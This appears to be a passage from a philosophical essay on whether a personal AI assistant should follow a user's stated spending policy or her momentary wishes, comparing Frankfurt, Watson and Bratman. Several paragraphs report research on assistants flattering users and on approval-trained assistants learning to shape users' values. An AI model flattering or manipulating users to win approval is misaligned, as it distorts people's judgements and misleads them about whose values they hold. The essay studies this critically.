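Evidence that assistants adjust to their users is easier to find than evidence that assistants change their users. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine language models descriptions of invented users. With these descriptions, the models offered more emotional validation and, when asked for personal advice, challenged the user's framing of the problem more often. In debates the effect on challenging the user went the other way. In longer exchanges, the one model tested abandoned its position more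 often when the challenger appealed to personal experience.

Kelley and Riedl also built a set of 250 conflicts between a long-term goal and an immediate preference, much like Lena's. GPT-4o wrote the detailed scenarios, following instructions that gave the AI agent a goal matching the person's long-term one. The test can therefore show whether a model keeps serving the long-term goal under pressure, but it is built on the assumption that the model should.

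Kelley and Riedl cite a study of real people by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering replies from a chatbot left users more convinced that they had behaved well and less willing to repair a quarrel. The flattery changed users' judgements about how to act, which are the kind of attitude an assistant should serve on Watson's account.

The largest study of real use is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to distorted beliefs, to value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or to actions inconsistent with their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. The study measured the potential for such effects and didn't follow users to see whether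 their values had changed.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. An assistant trained to earn their approval could therefore learn to supply people with values, and their approval would count as evidence that it was serving them well. The assistant can partly check for this in its own records. If Lena says in December that she has become a serious gamer, it can look up which of them raised the subject and show her.

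## What each account tells an assistant to do in one conflict

An assistant that records who first raised a subject can notice its own influence on Lena, but it still has to decide what to do with her order. For that it needs a target that passes four tests. The target has to determine what to do in the conflicts that actually come up. Lena has to be able to state it in advance, in her ordinary words. It has to outlast a passing mood, since otherwise it adds nothing to her latest message. And she has to be able to revise it, because people change their minds.

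It is hard to make a target both steady and open to revision. If an assistant always follows Lena's latest message, she can revise her plans whenever she likes, but a lapse on one bad Thursday can override the rule she made in September. Treating that rule as binding protects her from such lapses, but it also prevents her from changing the rule because of something she has learned since. A good target therefore has to distinguish a lapse from a change of mind.

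Some existing tools are designed simply to promote steadiness. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes "commitment interfaces", apps that hold a person to a goal she set earlier for her own screen time. These apps generally cut screen time more when they are harder to override, but she also can't revise a limit that she can't override.

Some tests of chatbots decide in advance what the user ought to want. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a case in which a user asks neutrally for advice on choosing between something pleasant now and something clearly better in the long run. A reply that plainly recommends the long-term option scores 0, the best mark. Setting out both sides without a recommendation scores 50, and recommending the treat because "you deserve it" scores 100. Kelley and Riedl likewise present the long-term goal in their scenarios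 as the user's "genuine" objective. This is a sensible way to catch flattery when everyone agrees which option is better, but the user has no way to revise the goal the researchers have set.

### The accounts as procedures

We can compare the accounts by writing each as a procedure for the assistant. The procedure for Watson is based on his 1975 account, and the one for Frankfurt on his 1971 paper.

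| Account | What the assistant needs to know | What takes precedence | What counts as a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Which desires compete, and which of them Lena now wants to act on | The desire she wants to act on, even over a stronger one | She now wants a different desire to win |
| Watson | The facts, and what she judges best when calm and honest with herself | Her calm judgement, over both a craving and a judgement that the craving has coloured | She calmly judges something else better |
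| Bratman | Her plans and policies, how she ranks her options now, and what she would regret | Her policy, unless she now ranks an alternative higher and wouldn't regret acting on that ranking | Her new ranking survives the check for regret |

Frankfurt's procedure does worst on the tests. People seldom say which of their desires they want to act on, and a second-order volition can change as quickly as a craving. Watson's procedure uses statements that people do make, but the assistant has to know whether Lena made them in a cool moment. Bratman's procedure starts from the $100 limit she has already stated, but then requires the assistant to make a forecast.

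Bratman's 2017 paper makes that forecast more precise than his 2005 essay, which leaves the time of the regret unspecified. Lena should imagine looking back from the end of her plan and judge her choice by what she believed when she made it. Annoyance at a price cut on Friday therefore doesn't count, but being sorry when enrolment opens does. The test is harder to apply to a rule about weeknights, which has no last day, than to a savings plan, which ends when she pays the fee. If each weeknight is a separate plan, the relevant regret may be what she feels on Friday morning.

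### Five versions of Thursday night

In the table, "save" means that ordering the console would fail Lena according to that account, and "order" means that it would serve her. Whether the assistant may refuse to place an order that fails her is a separate question. In version (e), she asks to switch courses, and the console isn't involved.

| Version | Frankfurt | Watson | Bratman |
|---|---|---|---|
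| (a) She wants the console and says it isn't worth it | Save, if she wants the desire to save to win | Save | Save |
| (b) She judges it worth it just this once, and would regret it | Order | Save, if the craving has coloured her judgement | Save, if she cares enough about keeping to her plans |
| (c) She has a new and lasting reason | Order | Order | Order |
| (d) She gave up the course in October but never cancelled the rule | Order, unless she still wants thrift to win | Order | Order |
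| (e) She judged two courses equally good, chose one, and now leans to the other | Switch, if she wants tonight's leaning to win | Either | Stay |

**(a) Not worth it.** This case is easy for Watson, because Lena's judgement and her craving plainly conflict, and for Bratman, because she ranks nothing above her policy and the assistant needn't ask about regret. Frankfurt's account also depends on which desire Lena wants to act on. "It isn't worth it" doesn't reveal that, though most people who say it at the checkout probably wish they could stop. If she says it cheerfully and is looking forward to being silly for once, Frankfurt's account supports placing the order. So may Watson's later view, on which a person can embrace something she doesn't judge best. The accounts therefore agree in (a) only if she is unhappy about wanting the console. An assistant could find out by asking, "Do you want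 me to talk you out of it?"

**(b) Just this once.** Here Lena's judgement has changed with her craving, and presumably her second-order volition has too. Frankfurt's account then favours the order, since it gives no weight to what she wanted in September or will want on Friday. Watson's and Bratman's accounts can both favour saving, but for different reasons, so they can also disagree. If she spends an hour with her budget, calmly decides that the fun is worth being sorry about later, and is right that she will be sorry, Watson's account favours ordering and Bratman's regret rule favours saving. If instead an advertisement has dazzled her, but she is easy-going and never minds what she has spent, Watson's account favours saving and the regret rule permits the order.

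Bratman's verdict on the easy-going Lena also depends on which of his arguments we use. In the 2005 essay, he argues separately that a general policy speaks for a person more than a preference about one occasion. That argument would favour saving whether or not she has regrets. Bratman leaves open how the two arguments fit together.

Bratman also sees a problem with sticking to the plan in (b). Someone decides in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that by evening he will think it a good idea to have more. If he keeps to his decision, he acts against what he thinks at the party, which looks like a failure to govern himself. If he drinks more, he breaks the connection with his plan, so neither choice is clearly self-governed. Bratman's answer relies on a planner's concern to govern her life over time, which can bring her judgement back into line with her plan, but other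 things may matter more to her. If Lena cares little about keeping to her plans, his account no longer favours saving, and an assistant can't tell from one late message how much she cares.

**(c) A lasting reason.** Suppose Lena's ten-year-old nephew came to live with her on Tuesday and will stay for a year. They have always got on best when playing games. She thinks having something to do together is worth putting off the course by a month or two, and she will still think so when he leaves. She wants to act on this reason, judges it good when calm and expects no regret, so all three accounts favour the order. On Bratman's account, she also keeps her higher-level plan to take the course and changes only the date.

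A craving can lead someone to invent reasons, though, and people often say "my nephew would love it" about something they want for themselves. The verdict depends on whether she would still think the reason was a good one if she weren't looking at consoles. Her rule applies only to weeknights, so an easy way to find out is for the assistant to offer to place the order on Saturday. If the reason is a lasting one, she will lose little by waiting two days.

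**(d) A rule without a point.** Lena mentioned in October that she had lost interest in the course, but she never cancelled the $100 limit. On Watson's account, her values no longer support the limit, so nothing she values counts against buying the console. On Bratman's account, the assistant first has to ask whether she still has the policy. If the limit remains only in the assistant's memory, it no longer guides her thinking, so it isn't a policy in his sense. If she still hesitates at the checkout, there is still a presumption in favour of the policy, but it gives way once she ranks the console higher and expects not to regret buying it.

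So a policy can still hold after Lena's reason for it is gone, but only as a presumption, and only until she reconsiders it. Bratman argues against giving it more weight than that because people normally form intentions on the basis of what they value, so treating the intention as a further consideration would count the same values twice. In (d), it would count a value that Lena no longer holds.

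Only Frankfurt's account can favour keeping the limit. If Lena still wishes, out of habit, that her thrifty desires would win, she has a second-order volition against the console, even though she sees no reason for that wish. She might also keep the limit because of the effort she has put in. Kanwal and Tran review research on sunk costs, in which people persist with a failing course of action they have already invested in, even when stopping would be best. Bratman discusses Thomas Kelly's suggestion that it can be sensible to want one's earlier efforts not to have been in vain. But Lena's $800 in savings isn't wasted if she spends some of it on something else she values.

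An assistant could avoid most of the trouble in (d) by recording what each rule is for. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that an artificial agent can use its commitments as assumptions when it makes further plans. If the assistant stored the course as an assumption behind the $100 limit, it could ask about the limit in October. *Proactive AI* (2026) similarly proposes that an assistant should be able to revise scheduled messages when something new happens and again when they fall due. A message scheduled in September, urging her to remember the course, should then never reach her in November.

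**(e) Two good courses.** In September Lena thought a bookkeeping course and a carpentry course equally good, and she chose bookkeeping. On Thursday she asks the assistant to switch her application to carpentry, though she has learned nothing new about either course. Her values don't favour either one, so on Watson's account the assistant may do as she asks. Frankfurt's account favours switching if she wants her new desire for carpentry to move her to act, but gives no answer if she merely notices that desire. Bratman would count the switch as shuffling, like that of Sartre's young man, and would say that by switching she governs herself less well over time.

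How strongly Bratman's account favours staying depends on what Lena means by "equally good". If she values each course at exactly 7, a concern for continuity worth 1 puts bookkeeping ahead, 8 to 7. But she may mean that she can't compare them. If a $50 discount on carpentry didn't settle the matter, that would be a sign of this, because the discount should decide between courses she values exactly equally. Bratman accepts that an extra consideration in favour of one of two incomparable options may leave them just as hard to compare. Her standpoint may then favour bookkeeping only weakly. She would also keep her broader plan to take a course if she switched, so switching would reduce her self-governance over time but not end it.

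Small changes to the story would remove the disagreement. If she has paid a non-refundable $150 deposit for bookkeeping, finishing what she started now costs her $150 less, and Watson can also count that in favor of finishing. If she has spent the autumn mending chairs and found that she loves it, her leaning is based on something she has learned, and (e) becomes a case like (c).

### Published attempts to apply the accounts

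No research paper seems to use Watson's or Bratman's account to define what an assistant should serve, though somebody may have proposed it on a forum or in a company document. Frankfurt has had more influence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) discusses "meta-preferences", a person's preferences about which of her preferences should take priority, and what should be given up for them. It argues that nobody can avoid meta-preferences by appealing to what a person would want with full information, enough time and no pressure, because the choice of those conditions is itself a meta-preference. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that recommender systems, which choose what people see on a website or app, should learn people's meta-preferences. It doesn't propose stopping these systems from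 ever changing people's tastes, because people often consent to the change. In version (b), though, Lena's meta-preference may shift along with her craving, and an assistant that served it would then place the order.

Brown (2026) gives a fuller application in *Recommended Selves*, arguing that social media feeds work against users' second-order desires because they rank posts by predicted behaviour. One simplified formula gives the chance of a comment three times the weight of the chance of a like, and the chance of a share ten times the weight. But someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, or stopped scrolling to talk to his spouse. Brown therefore wants these systems to ask people what they would like to see, perhaps in conversation.

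Researchers in this field have mostly used Bratman's theory for other purposes. *Proactive AI* cites him on the assistant's own planned messages, and *Acting with AI* (2026) uses his account of plans to help courts decide who is liable when a person and an AI system cause harm together.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) comes closest to version (b), because it asks how an assistant should evaluate its actions when a person's preferences change. One candidate is to judge every action by the person's initial preferences. The paper compares this to Derek Parfit's present-aim theory, on which a person should act on her present aims without giving special weight to her future ones. For Lena, the result depends on which preferences count as initial. The console order fails if the assistant's work with her began in September, but succeeds if each message begins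 a new task. The paper says that there may be no correct evaluation independent of time, and that even reasonable ones are difficult to settle on.

### A rule that combines the accounts

Watson's and Bratman's accounts seem to make up for each other's weaknesses, so an assistant might combine them. It would treat Lena's stated policies as the default, and depart from one if she judged that something else was better or that the policy no longer had a point. It would treat the new judgement as a lapse if she would later regret acting on it, and otherwise as a change of mind.

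This is close to the three-step rule in Bratman's 2005 essay, with two changes. A policy lapses as soon as Lena sees no value in what it protects, even if she hasn't yet found anything she would rather do. Regret counts only as evidence that a policy has lapsed, so the assistant could set it aside if it had reason to think the regret misguided.

The rule does well on all four tests. It gives an answer in every version of Thursday night: save in (a) and (b), order in (c) and (d), and stay with bookkeeping in (e), since a mere leaning isn't a judgement that carpentry is better. Lena has already stated most of the rule in her own words. It is steadier than her mood, because "just this once" doesn't override a policy she will be glad to have kept. She can still revise the policy on any evening by giving a reason she expects to stand by. On ordinary days the rule also requires very little of the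 assistant, which can follow the policy without forming a theory of who Lena really is.

Many people also seem glad to have their own limits as a default. Brown reports an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let people set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. With no incentive to do so, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, compared with the 11 percent of smokers who accepted a commitment contract. Like a screen limit, Lena's $100 rule would put no money at risk.

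### Where the combined rule fails

The rule gives the assistant little guidance if a user has no policies. Brown notes that when platforms offer controls over recommendations, many people see no value in using them, and there is no reason to think they will write spending rules for an assistant. Without a default, the assistant can rely only on the user's judgements and a guess about her regrets.

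The assistant might try to infer a policy from Lena's behaviour, but then it would face Brown's problem of the twelve-second video. If she has bought nothing above $100 on a weeknight for two months, she may have a rule against it, or she may have lacked the money, or she may not have found anything she wanted.

Asking her to adopt a policy is more honest. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* cites consumer research in which people state more stable preferences when prompted to reflect on trade-offs. But a policy made up to get past a set-up screen would fail Bratman's condition that she not hold it merely for expedience. The assistant's records would contain the same limit whether or not she met that condition.

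Borrowed policies are a more serious problem, because the check for regret may not catch them. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and, deep down, wants to be a painter. Her plans are stable and fit together well. Suppose she tells her assistant to cancel a $900 professional course and book a month in a studio. Under the combined rule, her career plan is the default. She may well expect to feel guilty about the studio, since her parents taught her what to feel guilty about. The rule would then count a good decision as a lapse. Bratman lets the presumption fail if a person distrusts how she came to have a policy, but people with borrowed policies often don't distrust them until something has begun to change.

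Rigid policies cause similar trouble. A man who has resolved never to spend money on restaurants may feel bad after every meal out, including his daughter's graduation dinner. His resolution would produce the regret that supports it. It would help to count only regret about what he lost, but the assistant would have to distinguish that from regret about breaking a rule, which even he may not be able to do.

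Some people regret very little. White, in *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent*, recalls Nietzsche's description of a thinker who treats his actions as experiments and takes both success and failure as answers. An assistant that relied on regret to tell lapses from changes of mind would mistake every lapse by such a user for a change of mind.

Some choices also change the person who will look back on them, so nobody can forecast the regrets. Carpentry might turn Lena into someone who can't imagine having sat through bookkeeping, and bookkeeping might do the reverse. She would then be glad of her choice either way, so a forecast of regret couldn't guide her. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whom *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* discusses, doubts that people have a rational basis for such decisions.

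*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's condition about regret and ties commitment to self-trust. An assistant could use the idea of self-trust by asking Lena whether she trusts her judgement in September more than her judgement late on Thursdays. She might be able to answer without predicting how she will feel in a year, but her answer could depend on when the assistant asks.

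An assistant with many users might predict Lena's regret better than she can. Suppose it knew that, of 1,000 people much like her who had broken a savings rule for a single purchase, 700 were sorry by the time their plan ended. Brown sides with Richard Pettigrew, who thinks it rational to consult the experience of similar people before a major decision such as having a child. Casey Doyle objects that what a person believes and intends is up to her, and that she gives this up if she simply defers to statistics about a group. Brown answers that his examples involve no such deference, because people can use what an algorithm shows them to raise a question and then answer it themselves. The assistant could likewise tell Lena about the 700 and let her decide whether she would be sorry too. If it used the figure to classify her order as a lapse without telling her, it would be serving a prediction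 about people like Lena, and she might be like the 300 who were not sorry.
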